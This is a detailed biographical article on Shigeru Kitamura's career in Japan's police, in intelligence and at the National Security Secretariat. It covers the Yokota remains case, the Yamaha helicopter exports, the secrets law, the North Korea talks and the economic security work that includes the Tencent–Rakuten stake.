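# Shigeru Kitamura: career from Japan's National Police Agency to head of the National Security Secretariat

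## Education and police career, 1980–2011

Shigeru Kitamura, born in Tokyo on 27 December 1956, is a Japanese police official who later ran two of the most important staffs serving the prime minister. He headed the Cabinet Intelligence and Research Office (CIRO) from December 2011 to September 2019, and the National Security Secretariat (NSS) from then until July 2021. Since leaving government he has worked as a consultant, government adviser and commentator on economic security.

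CIRO was the intelligence office that served the prime minister directly until the National Intelligence Bureau replaced it in July 2026. The NSS is the permanent staff of the National Security Council, the committee of ministers that decides Japan's foreign and defence policy. Economic security means protecting a country's supplies, infrastructure and technology from foreign pressure or loss, and using economic measures for security purposes.

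### The National Police Agency and its career officers

Kitamura first worked for the National Police Agency (NPA), Japan's central police body, which sets policy and supervises the prefectural police forces. Those forces carry out investigations and make arrests, so an official at NPA headquarters may oversee a case for years without running it. This makes it harder to tell what Kitamura himself did.

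The agency recruits a small number of graduates as future senior officials and moves them often between posts in Tokyo, prefectural commands, embassies and other parts of government. Takashi Murata, profiled by the drug company Daiichi Sankyo in *Takashi Murata*, is a typical example. He joined in 1984, ran the Okinawa police, headed criminal investigation in the Tokyo force, ran the Osaka police and then led the agency's Security Bureau. He became ambassador to Finland in 2019 and moved to the prime minister's office in 2022. Shunichi Kuryu, profiled in Aspirant Group's *Senior Advisor*, joined in 1981, worked in the prefectures and the Foreign Ministry, rose to head the agency and then served as deputy chief cabinet secretary until 2024.

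Police careers like Kitamura's have regularly included intelligence posts, and his move to CIRO fit that pattern. Japan built its postwar system without a separate foreign spy service, and the police already had officers in every prefecture watching foreign agents and extremist groups, with a Security Bureau in Tokyo to collate their findings. CIRO started in 1952 as a research office in the prime minister's secretariat, according to its *Recruitment Guide 2026* (2026). The first person to hold the title of Director of Cabinet Intelligence, Kazuhiro Sugita, had led the Security Bureau, according to Jiji Press' *Former Japan Top Bureaucrat Sugita Dies at 84*. So had the last, Kazuya Hara, whom the government chose in July 2026 as the first head of the new National Intelligence Bureau, according to Jiji Press' *Hara Named Head of Japan's New National Intelligence Bureau*.

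### France, Tokushima and the Security Bureau

Kitamura went to Kaisei Academy in Tokyo, studied law at the University of Tokyo and entered the NPA in 1980. The agency later sent him to the École nationale d'administration, the school that trained France's senior civil servants. He returned to France to serve as attaché for internal affairs, security and intelligence at the Japanese embassy in Paris from February 1992 to March 1994, according to *Shigeru Kitamura*, a biography published by American Global Strategies, the American consulting firm he now advises.

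His memoir, *Gaiji Keisatsu Hiroku* ("Secret Record of the Foreign-Affairs Police", 2023), has a chapter on the Japanese Red Army, a militant group that mounted attacks abroad in the 1970s. The chapter opens with the news that he was to study in France, then covers the pursuit of the group's members overseas, the struggle to bring the fugitive Yoshimi Tanaka back to Japan, and the simultaneous detention of five members in Beirut. Another chapter covers the Russian connections of Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Because Kitamura chose which episodes to tell, they are a better guide to how he sees his career than to how much he contributed to each operation.

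Early in his career, Kitamura also served as a local police chief and held posts in the Security Bureau and the Traffic Bureau. In August 2002 he became head of the prefectural police in Tokushima, on the island of Shikoku. He returned to Tokyo in April 2004 as chief of the Security Division and moved four months later to the Foreign Affairs Division, where the two main themes of his later career took shape.

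### What the foreign-affairs police do

The foreign-affairs police deal with the activities of foreign states and international militants in Japan. The publisher of the Taiwanese edition of Kitamura's memoir, *外事警察秘錄* (2026), describes officers who monitor foreign intelligence activity, track suspects, pursue international criminals and exchange information with other countries. During Kitamura's police years Japan had no general law against espionage, so officers often had to build a case on another offence, such as an unlicensed export.

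A recent case from Osaka illustrates this work. The prefectural police's report on their activities in 2024 describes the arrest of a Russian trader who had shipped personal watercraft to Russia after declaring South Korea as the destination. The charge was a violation of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which Japan uses to control sensitive exports and screen foreign investment. The NPA's Foreign Affairs Division in Tokyo supervises such cases nationwide. It got a dedicated economic security office only in April 2022, as Yamada (2025), the head of that office, explained in *Japanese Police Efforts to Ensure Economic Security*. When Kitamura ran the division, it handled cases of leaked technology along with counter-espionage and North Korea.

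### The abductions and the tie with Abe

North Korean agents abducted Japanese citizens in the 1970s and 1980s, taking some from Japan and luring others from Europe. The Japanese government recognises 17 victims. The youngest, Megumi Yokota, was 13 when agents seized her in Niigata in 1977.

For years the police and the government were slow to act on these cases. Keiko Arimoto had been missing for 19 years when the police recognised her disappearance as an abduction on 11 March 2002 and opened a special investigation. A month later, the former wife of one of the militants who hijacked a Japanese airliner to North Korea in 1970 testified in a Tokyo court that she had tricked Arimoto into going to North Korea. Even then, the government promised only to keep talking patiently, according to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *I Took Keiko Arimoto to North Korea*. Two Japanese men whom a letter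 had placed in North Korea with Arimoto were not recognised as abductees until Pyongyang supplied a list of names.

That list came at the September 2002 summit, where Kim Jong-il apologised to Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi for what he called rogue agents. In a memo for the University of British Columbia, Boynton describes how the saturation news coverage that followed in Japan strengthened right-wing groups demanding a harder line. Five victims returned to Japan that year. Kitamura had only just arrived in Tokushima, so he was not responsible for the breakthrough or the victims' return.

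Kitamura became involved in the Yokota case in 2004. North Korea had admitted abducting her but maintained that she was dead. In November, three months after he took over the Foreign Affairs Division, it handed Japan what it described as her remains. The headings of the first chapter of Kitamura's memoir outline his role: a first visit to North Korea as division chief, opposition to the trip from inside the police, interviews with doctors and nurses, a report to Yokota's parents, and tests on the bones at two separate places. The DNA did not match. The government's Headquarters for the Abduction Issue also states in *Bringing Them Home* that the analysis found DNA that was not hers, and that North Korea has never produced convincing evidence of her death.

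Here the police did more than support the diplomats. Pyongyang's version of the best-known case now depended on an object that Japanese investigators could examine, and their result contradicted it. But the finding did not lead to anyone's return. In June 2026 Minoru Kihara, the minister in charge of the issue, still gave the same figures of 17 victims and five returns in his keynote speech to an online UN symposium.

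Biographical accounts trace Kitamura's closeness to Shinzo Abe to this work. Some say the two men cooperated while Abe was deputy chief cabinet secretary, but the dates make that doubtful. Abe held the post in December 2002, when Yokota's father told him that he would not travel to North Korea, as Sakurai (2003) recounts in *Success in North Korea Diplomacy Requires a Single Japanese Channel*. Kitamura was then in Tokushima. By the time he took charge of the abduction cases in August 2004, Abe had moved to a senior party post. If the relationship did grow out of Kitamura's time in the Foreign Affairs Division, it probably formed between 2004 and 2006, when Abe was first a leading party politician and then chief cabinet secretary, the government's top spokesman.

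In September 2006, Abe became prime minister and Kitamura became one of his executive secretaries, the officials who manage a prime minister's daily business and liaise with the ministries. Thirteen years later, Jiji Press cited that job in *Abe to Strengthen Prime Minister's Office Lead on Abductions* when it described Kitamura as a known Abe confidant.

### Yamaha Motor and the export of technology

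In *What Is "Economic Security"?*, an article he published after retiring, Kitamura recalls handling many violations of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act and seeing how easily advanced Japanese technology left the country. He gives the example of Yamaha Motor, which made motorcycles and also the RMAX, a remote-controlled helicopter that Japanese farmers used to spray crops.

The model, the RMAX L181, had satellite positioning and could fly a programmed route without a pilot. It also had spray tanks, which the government feared someone could fill with chemical or biological agents. Yamaha maintained that it needed no export licence because technical limits ruled out military use. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *International Export Control Observer* (2007) describes both positions and traces the case from its rather accidental beginning.

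Police in Fukuoka were investigating a Tokyo company suspected of illegally employing Chinese nationals. Some of the papers they seized pointed to Yamaha sales, going back to July 2001, to Beijing BVE Technology, an aerial-photography company. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which licenses exports, obtained the papers in August 2005. On 21 December Yamaha tried to send another helicopter to China, but customs officers in Nagoya noticed flaws in the paperwork and stopped it. Ministry inspectors were at Yamaha's headquarters the next day.

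The ministry filed a complaint with a joint team from the Shizuoka and Fukuoka police. Officers from both forces and Nagoya customs raided the company at 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2006. Yamaha Motor (2006) announced the raid the same day and promised full cooperation. One of its executives told reporters that the company did not recognise the export as illegal, according to The Japan Times' *Yamaha tied to sensitive China exports* (2006). Yamaha acknowledged nine earlier exports. Investigators suspected eleven, including one in 2003 to Poly Technologies, a company supervised by the Chinese army, as The Japan Times reported in *Yamaha probed over China exports*.

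Abe, then chief cabinet secretary, called the affair "very regrettable", according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian. He also said the helicopters could transport weapons of mass destruction, according to VOA's *Japanese Police Raid Yamaha Over Helicopter Sales to China*. Abe therefore already knew about the case when he brought Kitamura into his office months later.

After another thirteen months, the joint task force arrested three employees on 23 February 2007. The most damaging material came from the company's own files. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, drawing on reports in the Asahi Shimbun newspaper, describes a December 2003 memorandum of correspondence in which the Chinese buyers said the helicopters were for the military. According to company records, BVE also told Yamaha in 2004 that the Chinese army hoped to buy about 100 more within two or three years.

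Prosecutors released the three employees on 16 March. The employees had admitted guilt, but the prosecutors doubted that they could prove a deliberate violation. They filed a summary indictment against the company alone, using a simplified procedure for lesser penalties. Three days later a court in Hamamatsu fined Yamaha ¥1 million, then about $8,500, which was half the maximum the Mail & Guardian had reported at the time of the raid. The ministry imposed an administrative sanction in May. Yamaha Motor accepted it in its *Notice concerning the administrative sanction* (2007) and conceded shortcomings in its export controls.

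Kitamura writes that Yamaha "deliberately under-declared" what the helicopters could do, and that the Chinese army probably put them to military use. In the first claim he goes further than the prosecutors did, since they decided that they could not prove intent by the three people they had arrested. The second claim is plausible given the buyer's connections, but the fine for an attempted export did not settle it.

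Kitamura headed the Foreign Affairs Division when the Fukuoka papers surfaced, when customs stopped the shipment and when the police raided the company. His division supervised the foreign-affairs work of both forces, and it would have been odd for headquarters to stay out of an investigation that also involved a ministry and the customs service. By the time of the arrests, however, he had been in the prime minister's office for five months. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies attributes the investigation to the two forces, the ministry and customs, and does not mention him. It seems fair to credit him only with supervising the opening phase. He does not claim more himself, and presents the case as one of those that showed him how technology was leaking abroad.

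On 5 March 2007, while Yamaha's employees were still in custody, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued *On the Implementation of Strict Export Control* (2007), warning companies about a series of suspected export violations. The ministry had carried out 116 on-site inspections in the previous year. Some later defendants were punished more severely than Yamaha, according to cases listed in Shinshu University's *Penalties for Violations*. In July 2009 a court fined one company ¥47 million for exporting machine tools under falsified performance data and gave four of its staff suspended prison terms. The maximum prison sentence, five years at the time of the Yamaha raid, later rose to ten.

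Export cases also carry a risk that Kitamura's example does not show, because they can depend on technical rules that the police may misread. In a later case, prosecutors charged Okawara Kakohki, a maker of industrial spray dryers, and three individuals with unlicensed exports, then dropped the charges just before the trial because they doubted that the controls covered the machines. Two of the accused had spent almost a year in detention. The third fell ill in custody and died without learning that the charges had been dropped. CISTEC, a Japanese export-control information centre, recounts this in its *Commentary on the Tokyo High Court Ruling* (2025). The NPA later published a review of its own Foreign Affairs Division's conduct, which CISTEC discusses in *On the Reports of the National Police Agency and the Supreme Public Prosecutors Office* (2025). Kitamura had left the police's foreign-affairs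 work in 2011 and has no evident link to the case, but it suggests that police can err by pursuing a case as well as by acting too late.

### Return to the police, 2007–2011

Abe resigned in September 2007, after a year in office, and Kitamura went back to the NPA. He headed the Criminal Affairs Planning Division, which was outside his speciality, and in April 2009 became chief of police in Hyogo, the prefecture that includes Kobe. A year later he returned to foreign affairs as director-general of the Foreign Affairs and Intelligence Department, which includes the division he had run from 2004.

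He held that post from April 2010 to October 2011, under governments of the Democratic Party of Japan, Abe's opponents. During his first year, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near the disputed Senkaku Islands, and China halted exports of rare earths, metals that Japanese manufacturers needed. Kitamura later cited the episode as an example of how one state can attack another by economic means. On 27 December 2011, his fifty-fifth birthday, he became Director of Cabinet Intelligence under Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda.

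## Director of Cabinet Intelligence, 2011–2019

Noda appointed Kitamura to the intelligence post while Abe was in opposition. Abe kept him on after the Liberal Democratic Party returned to power in December 2012, and Kitamura became the longest-serving head of CIRO, as Chou (2023) notes in *The Coordination and Cooperation between Policy Sector and Intelligence Agencies in Japan*.

Noda followed custom when he appointed Kitamura from a senior post in the NPA secretariat, since every previous head of CIRO had come from the police. Kitamura's tenure of almost eight years probably owed more to Abe, whom he had already served as secretary.

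### How CIRO worked

CIRO's 2011 recruitment brochure describes the office as the prime minister's "eyes and ears". Its domestic, international and economic departments gathered and analysed whatever information the prime minister's office wanted. A satellite centre ran Japan's optical and radar reconnaissance satellites and interpreted their images. Another centre worked around the clock, with dedicated lines to ministries and news agencies and live video from police and military helicopters, so that CIRO could alert the prime minister within minutes of an earthquake or an attack.

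Much of the rest came from other agencies. The NPA supplied police intelligence on foreign agents and extremists, the Foreign Ministry supplied what it learned abroad, and the Defence Ministry supplied military intelligence, including intercepted communications. The Public Security Intelligence Agency, a Justice Ministry body that watches groups it considers subversive, also contributed. In 2008 the government added the finance and economy ministries, the financial regulator and the coast guard to this group.

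Chou writes that the satellites were CIRO's only means of collecting its own intelligence. This is stronger than the brochure's account, but in both, the office's main advantage was that it could combine material that each ministry saw only in part.

In the formal process, the Cabinet Intelligence Council, which normally met twice a year under the chief cabinet secretary, set the priorities. A lower council of bureau chiefs turned these into requests, which the Director passed to the agencies. CIRO's analysts combined the replies into a draft assessment, which went to the senior council after the bureau chiefs approved it. This was too slow for daily use, so the Director also briefed the prime minister and the chief cabinet secretary regularly, and immediately when something was urgent.

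At Abe's request, Kitamura increased the Director's briefings to the prime minister from one a week to two. He gave one alone, and to the other he brought the heads of the police, defence, foreign-ministry, public-security and satellite intelligence services to report to Abe themselves. According to Chou, this gave them a stronger sense of responsibility than they had when they handed their material to CIRO and heard no more about it. Kitamura still met the service heads regularly and coordinated what each would tell the prime minister.

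He needed such arrangements because his legal powers were weak. No law obliged other agencies to share information with CIRO, and Kazuhiro Sugita, who had once run the office, said that even the NPA had been reluctant to do so. When agencies disagreed, CIRO tended to present their views side by side or settle on vague wording. Other ministries also doubted the analytical skills of an office run largely by police officers.

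The creation of the National Security Council in December 2013, and of the NSS a month later, gave CIRO a new customer for its intelligence but also a competitor. CIRO remained responsible for gathering and analysing intelligence, although a 2015 review by the PHP Research Institute, a Japanese think tank, observed that some people wrongly expected the council to do this. But the NSS had a statutory right to ask ministries for information, and agencies could now take important news there first.

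The Director also ranked below the head of the NSS. In August 2013 the Asahi Shimbun reported a plan to turn CIRO into a cabinet intelligence bureau under a more senior chief. The government denied it and sent no such bill to parliament. Kitamura later wrote that Japan should have created such a bureau, because the law treated the Director as an aide to the chief cabinet secretary and others rather than the head of an independent agency. Japan did not make the change until 2026, after he had left office.

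Kitamura had more success in a contest with the Foreign Ministry. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the government set up a unit to collect intelligence on international terrorism. The unit was formally part of the Foreign Ministry but took its orders from the prime minister's office. Both the ministry and the police wanted to control it. Kitamura took the lead, and a police officer became its chief. Chou says this caused deep resentment among the diplomats.

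### What the meetings with Abe show

Japanese news organisations publish the prime minister's movements every day, often to the minute. In 2017 the public broadcaster NHK used these reports to work out whom Abe met most, and Kitamura came first, according to Chou.

The entry for 25 June 2014, translated by Asia Policy Point (2014), a Washington research group, illustrates what the schedules contain. Kitamura and Shotaro Yachi, the head of the NSS, went in to see Abe at 4:56 p.m. Yachi left at 5:06 and Kitamura at 5:25, so Kitamura had 19 minutes without Yachi, but the entry does not record what he and Abe discussed. The schedules also have gaps, as the political analysis site Observing Japan points out in *The Prime Minister's Time*.

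The job itself partly explains the high number of meetings, since two fixed briefings a week add up to about a hundred a year. Kitamura's successor as Director, Hiroaki Takizawa, was the third most frequent visitor in Fumio Kishida's first year as prime minister, and nobody calls him a Kishida confidant for that reason. The NHK ranking is good evidence that Kitamura had regular access to Abe, some of it private, but not that Abe took his advice.

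In a 2021 book, Kitamura wrote that the Director represents the intelligence agencies, links them to decision-makers, and advises the prime minister's office on policy. Advising on policy is hard to reconcile with the usual principle that intelligence officials should report facts and leave policy to others, so that they have no stake in what the facts turn out to be.

### The Specially Designated Secrets Act

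The plan for a stronger secrecy law also predated Abe's return. In November 2010 a coast guard officer posted video of the Senkaku collision online. The Democratic Party government then asked an expert panel to examine the protection of secrets, and in August 2011 the panel recommended new legislation. Abe's government took up the idea, and parliament passed the Specially Designated Secrets Act on 6 December 2013. It came into force a year later.

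The Act lets the heads of ministries and agencies classify information in four fields: defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counter-terrorism. The information must not already be public, and its disclosure must threaten severe damage to national security. Each designation lasts up to five years. A ministry can renew it up to a total of 30 years, or up to 60 with the cabinet's approval. A few categories, such as codes and human sources, can stay secret longer. Officials and contractors must pass a background check before they handle the material.

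Someone who handles these secrets and deliberately leaks them faces up to ten years in prison. The ordinary maximum for a civil servant who broke confidentiality had been one year. Anyone who incites a leak or conspires in one faces up to five years, even without access to the secrets.

This last provision alarmed journalists because their job includes persuading officials to talk. Lawyers' groups and press organisations also objected that the four fields were vague enough to cover information that merely embarrassed officials, and that the public could not challenge a classification it did not know about. Frank La Rue, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, warned of a threat to whistleblowers and to journalists who reported on secrets. The government answered with a clause that treats news-gathering as legitimate if it serves the public interest and does not use illegal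 or "extremely unjust" means. Reporters' protection would depend on how prosecutors and judges interpreted that clause.

Oversight is mostly internal. A committee of senior officials and an inspector in the Cabinet Office check the classifications, and an advisory council of outside experts comments on the rules. Each house of parliament has an eight-member board that receives a yearly report and can ask to see secrets. The government can refuse these requests, and the boards' recommendations are not binding.

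Abe's government argued that allies would not share sensitive intelligence with a country that punished leaks so lightly, and that the new National Security Council could not work without such intelligence. The first argument is reasonable, since an agency that shares a secret has to trust the recipient's officials. But sharing began before the Act. Japan and the United States had signed an agreement on protecting military information in 2007, and Japan's signals intelligence directorate was preparing to discuss its operations with the American National Security Agency (NSA) in February 2013, ten months before the vote. A leaked NSA memo from 2008 even described the directorate as too compartmentalised. The Act may well have deepened the sharing, but the government could not publish the evidence that would prove it.

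The biography of Kitamura published by American Global Strategies calls "his role in establishing" the Act one of his key achievements. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's biography has the same sentence, so it adds no independent support. Akahata, the newspaper of the Japanese Communist Party, which opposed the law, wrote that he had played a leading role in pushing for it, according to Japan Press Weekly (2016). Admirers and opponents both had reason to exaggerate his role, and none of these accounts names a decision he made. Firmer evidence comes from the work of CIRO, which drafted the bill and negotiated its wording with the ministries while Kitamura was Director, and remained responsible for protecting the secrets afterwards. However, the expert panel had recommended the law before he arrived, and Abe's cabinet submitted it to parliament.

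Ministries had made 382 designations by the end of 2014 and more than 700 by the end of 2023, most of them in the Defence Ministry. The best-known cases of the Act's first decade involved the armed forces rather than the press. In December 2022 the Defence Ministry dismissed a navy captain for passing secrets to a retired senior officer, and military police referred the captain to prosecutors. In 2024 the ministry disciplined personnel after finding that people without clearance had worked with designated secrets, including on warships. The worst fears of 2013 had not come true by then, though arrest figures do not measure how many officials had stopped talking to reporters.

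### Surveillance and secrecy

In May 2018 the American news site The Intercept and NHK published a joint investigation of Japan's electronic eavesdropping. The Intercept's *The Untold Story of Japan's Secret Spy Agency* is mainly about the Defence Ministry's Directorate for Signals Intelligence, which had about 1,700 staff and at least six listening stations. It draws on interviews with current and former officials and on a presentation leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor.

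According to the presentation, a base at Tachiarai in southern Japan intercepted internet traffic passing through satellites. In mid-2012 it collected records of about 200,000 internet sessions a week. Around the turn of the year the directorate began using the system to look for cyberattacks, and the rate rose to 500,000 an hour. The directorate identified a single email linked to an apparent attack from these records, and it asked the NSA for help with the volume.

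Japanese law forbids tapping landlines without a court order. Legal experts told The Intercept that satellite interception was legally unclear because no precedent limited it. But one serving official said the directorate's use of XKEYSCORE, an American system for searching people's emails, chats and browsing histories, was "not permissible" under the constitution.

The Defence Ministry refused to discuss the satellite programme. Its spokesman said that the country's interception was lawful, focused on military activity and cyberthreats, and did not collect the general public's information. He would not explain how the systems distinguished between the two. The Intercept acknowledged that it was unclear whether the Tachiarai base collected Japanese citizens' communications.

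The article calls Kitamura the "powerful figure" at the head of CIRO, which it describes as the ultimate beneficiary of the intelligence and as overseeing the directorate. CIRO certainly received defence intelligence, but the claim that it oversaw the directorate is more doubtful, because it could not legally compel other agencies to report to it. Collection grew during Kitamura's first years as Director, but the article does not show that he ordered the growth or knew its scale.

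The reporter Gallagher (2018) wrote that he had never met a more institutionally secretive group than Japan's intelligence officials. Their secrecy is probably the more telling criticism of the system in which Kitamura worked. The Intercept reported that the directorate had no independent oversight, and the parliamentary boards created under the secrets law examine how ministries classify information, not whom the agencies watch.

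CIRO's domestic work could also easily shift from serving the government to serving the governing party, because the office answers directly to the prime minister and has a very flexible remit. Its 2011 brochure defines the office's subject as information on the cabinet's important policies, and describes these as changing with political, economic and social conditions. This weakness in the office's design does not prove that Kitamura misused it, but outsiders had little means of finding out whether he did.

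### Secret talks with North Korea

By 2018 Kitamura was also acting as an envoy. North Korean leader Kim Jong-un met the leaders of China, South Korea and the United States that year, and Abe wanted his own summit with Kim to resolve the abductions issue. The Washington Post reported in August that Kitamura had met a senior North Korean official, Kim Song Hye, in Vietnam in July without telling the Americans. According to The Japan Times, this irritated US officials because they had regularly briefed Tokyo on their own talks. Chief Cabinet Secretary Yoshihide Suga declined to comment on the meeting, according to BloombergQuint's *Japan Denies Report Trump Brought Up Pearl Harbor in Trade Talks* (2018).

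The Mongolia meeting came to light on 18 October, when Kyodo News reported that Kitamura had visited Ulaanbaatar from about 6 to 8 October. Kyodo's unnamed sources said he met North Korean officials there, including a senior figure from the United Front Department, a party intelligence organ that deals mainly with South Korea. According to the South China Morning Post's version of the report, *Intelligence meetings may be paving the way for meeting between Shinzo Abe*, an unnamed senior Japanese official confirmed the meeting and had heard that the two sides discussed how to resolve the abductions. Kyodo compared Abe's use of an intelligence chief to President Trump's reliance on the CIA to prepare for his summit with Kim that June.

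One possible subject of the meeting was Minoru Tanaka, a Japanese man who disappeared in 1978. North Korea had long denied that he entered the country, then unofficially told Japan that he had. Kyodo suggested only that Kitamura might have discussed how to confirm Tanaka's whereabouts, but UPI later wrote that Kitamura had reportedly obtained new information about him in Ulaanbaatar. The Japanese government did not comment publicly on Tanaka's entry into North Korea or the meeting.

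The contacts seem to have continued. Fuji News Network reported that Kitamura led a delegation to another meeting in Ulaanbaatar on 9 November. The Yomiuri Shimbun reported that Japan used the talks to ask for a summit. Suga again declined to discuss the reports, saying only that the government was working through "various channels".

Little is known of North Korea's account. Song Il Ho, its ambassador for talks with Japan, in effect acknowledged the Vietnam contact to a Japanese visitor in October but said it had brought no substantial progress towards a summit, according to The Japan Times. No summit followed while Abe was in office, and no further abductee came home. In June 2024 the Japanese government was still hoping for high-level talks that would lead to a summit, according to Radio Free Asia's *Japan tight-lipped on report of meeting with North Korea in Mongolia*.

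These failures did not count against Kitamura. In September 2019 Jiji Press reported that the Foreign Ministry's official channel had produced no breakthrough either, and that Abe's territorial talks with Russia had stalled. One government source thought the abductions were the only issue on which Abe could still hope for a diplomatic legacy. Abe was by then preparing to make Kitamura head of the NSS, a post many had expected to go to another diplomat.

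## Head of the National Security Secretariat, 2019–2021

Kitamura became head of the NSS on 13 September 2019, when the diplomat Shotaro Yachi left the post. After almost eight years of supplying prime ministers with intelligence, he was now responsible for preparing the government's foreign and defence policy.

### What the council and its staff do

The core of the National Security Council is a meeting of the prime minister, the foreign and defence ministers and the chief cabinet secretary. When the NSS opened in January 2014, it had one deputy head from the Foreign Ministry and one from the Defence Ministry, as The Japan Times (2014) reported. About 60 officials on loan from those ministries, the NPA and other agencies worked in six teams, according to China Daily (2014).

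Besides serving the council, the NSS helps the prime minister and the chief cabinet secretary make decisions, and formulates and coordinates basic foreign and defence policy, according to the Cabinet Secretariat, the central office to which both the NSS and CIRO belonged. For example, Kitamura's successor, Takeo Akiba, led the drafting of the National Security Strategy of late 2022, Jiji Press reported. In it, the government decided that Japan should be able to strike back at an attacker's territory.

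An intelligence chief might tell the prime minister what North Korea was doing, while the head of the NSS would propose a response and get the ministries to agree on it. Kitamura had already gone beyond the usual intelligence role while at CIRO by acting as an envoy. At the NSS, advising on policy and talking to foreign governments were ordinary parts of the job.

He also moved up in rank, because the intelligence chief did not gain equal standing with the head of the NSS until July 2026, according to Jiji Press.

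### A policeman in a diplomat's post

Up to 2026, Kitamura was the only head of the NSS who had not come from the Foreign Ministry. His predecessor, Yachi, had been the ministry's top career official during Abe's first term. Kitamura's three successors were also diplomats. Akiba joined the ministry in 1982, and Masataka Okano, who took over in January 2025, joined in 1987. Keiichi Ichikawa, appointed in October 2025, joined in 1989, according to The Japan Times.

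Jiji Press treated the appointment as Abe's choice of a confidant, but it was also a gain for the police. With Kitamura at the NSS, former police officials held four of the main security posts around the prime minister. Kazuhiro Sugita, the former Security Bureau chief, was already deputy chief cabinet secretary. Hiroaki Takizawa took over CIRO, and Yoshiki Okita, the cabinet's crisis manager, had run the Tokyo police. The appointment was a larger defeat for the diplomats than the one four years earlier, when they lost the contest over the counter-terrorism unit to Kitamura.

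Abe's trust in Kitamura probably explains the appointment better than the growing power of the police. The police had a customary claim to the top post at CIRO but not at the NSS, and they did not keep the NSS post after Kitamura left.

### The economic division

The NSS opened its economic division in April 2020, seven months after Kitamura arrived. In *What Is "Economic Security"?*, he calls the division the "control tower" for security in the economic field, responsible for policy planning and overall coordination. The ministries kept their legal powers. The Finance Ministry screened foreign investment together with the ministry responsible for each industry, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry licensed exports.

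Kitamura gives a police officer's reason for creating it. Foreign intelligence agencies used to look for military and political secrets, he writes, but now they also target companies' advanced technology. Civilian products such as drones have military uses, and China's policy is to combine its civilian and military industries. He had learned the same lesson from the Yamaha helicopters 15 years earlier.

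Outside observers described the division's purpose in similar terms. *Japan's Economic Security and the Role of the Private Sector*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, linked the division to China's rising influence and its merging of civilian and military technology, and added that the results remained to be seen. The French think tank Ifri gave a broader explanation, that Japan had concluded it could not protect national security without including economics. Ifri cited the shortage of protective equipment during the pandemic, when some producing countries banned exports, and China's restrictions on Australian beef, coal, barley and wine. Most of these restrictions came after April 2020, so they help explain why the division soon looked timely, but not why Japan set it up.

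In its first month, the new unit also joined the government's response to COVID-19, according to *Japan Digest* (2020), from the Indian defence research institute IDSA.

By 11 July 2021, four days after Kitamura retired, the division had 20 members. Toshihiko Fujii, from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, led it. He oversaw four councillors (a senior civil service rank) from the finance, communications and foreign ministries and the NPA. Kitamura's list of the division's leaders includes no one from the Defence Ministry.

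The cases that Kitamura associates with the division help explain this mixture. One concerned the messaging app Line, whose contractors in China could view users' personal data. Another involved a dispute between Toshiba, which had nuclear and quantum cryptography businesses, and its foreign shareholders. A third concerned Japanese scientists' links with a Chinese recruitment programme. No single ministry was responsible for all of these, and several had reasons to see the same case differently. For example, a ministry that wants foreign capital for Japanese companies may worry less about a Chinese shareholder than the police do. With only 20 people, the division could not investigate many companies itself, so it depended on information from the ministries.

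American Global Strategies says that Kitamura "led the establishment" of the division, and he describes himself as responsible for setting it up. Neither source is independent, but their claims are more convincing than the similar one about the secrets law, because the division opened during his first year running the organisation it was part of. They do not show who first had the idea.

### Tencent's stake in Rakuten

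The division's best-documented test came in March 2021, when the Chinese internet company Tencent bought 3.65% of Rakuten. Rakuten, best known in Japan for its online shopping mall, also ran a mobile phone network and held personal data on its customers.

Rakuten was raising ¥242 billion, then about $2.2 billion, to expand in mobile services, finance and AI. Japan Post would hold 8.32% of the company, while Tencent and the American retailer Walmart took smaller stakes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rakuten to Raise $2.2 Billion as Japan Post, Tencent Invest* (2021). Tencent bought 57,382,900 shares through its subsidiary Image Frame Investment, as Shine's *Tencent to purchase 3.65% stake in Rakuten* reported. Kitamura says Tencent paid about ¥65.7 billion.

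The English translation of his essay dates the deal to March 2020, a year too early. Rakuten's *Notice Regarding Partial Completion of Payment for Issuance of New Shares* (2021) records that the company's board approved the share issue on 12 March 2021. The translation also calls Tencent the "majority shareholder", which is impossible with a stake of 3.65%.

The year matters because the law had changed in between. Parliament unanimously amended the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act on 22 November 2019, according to CISTEC's *2019年改正外為法に係る政省令・告示案について* (2020). Previously, foreign investors had to notify the government in advance only when acquiring at least 10% of a listed company in a sensitive industry. The amendment lowered this threshold to 1% and also required notice before a foreign investor took certain later steps to influence a company, such as seeking a board seat. The new rules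 came into force on 8 May 2020 and were to apply in full from 7 June, according to the law firm Nishimura & Asahi (2020). A 3.65% stake would therefore have been far below the threshold in March 2020 but was well above it a year later.

Tencent still did not have to give advance notice, because the same amendment had created an exemption. According to the Finance Ministry, an investor can use it by agreeing to conditions that include not taking a board seat or seeking access to confidential technical information, and must report the purchase afterwards. In the most sensitive industries, the investor must meet further conditions, including staying out of board meetings. Tencent said its investment was purely financial and that it would take no part in management. Rakuten's chief executive, Hiroshi Mikitani, also said Tencent would not be involved in running the company.

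The exemption was meant to spare officials from examining the many small purchases by ordinary funds that the 1% threshold would otherwise have required them to review. According to Finance Ministry figures, advance notifications of investment purchases rose from 500 in fiscal 2018 to 1,855 in 2019, when the government added software and other information technology businesses to the list of sensitive industries. They fell to 1,281 in 2020, when investors could use the exemption for most of the year. But the exemption depended on investors' promises about their conduct, and a Chinese technology company could make the same promises as a pension fund.

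Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company looked forward to "pursuing strategic cooperation" with Rakuten in digital entertainment and e-commerce. This suggested that Tencent wanted more from the investment than dividends, but it did not contradict the terms of the exemption, because companies can cooperate commercially without sharing board seats or confidential technology.

Kitamura writes that he first learned of the deal from the front page of the Nikkei newspaper on 13 March. Worried, he telephoned the official in charge at the economic division. Although he headed the government's "control tower", the law made it likely that he would find out this way. An exempt investor did not have to file anything beforehand. Even a full notification would have gone through the Bank of Japan to the finance minister and the minister responsible for the industry, and the NSS would have heard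 about it only if they passed it on. The new division was therefore trying to coordinate a response to a deal that Rakuten had already announced.

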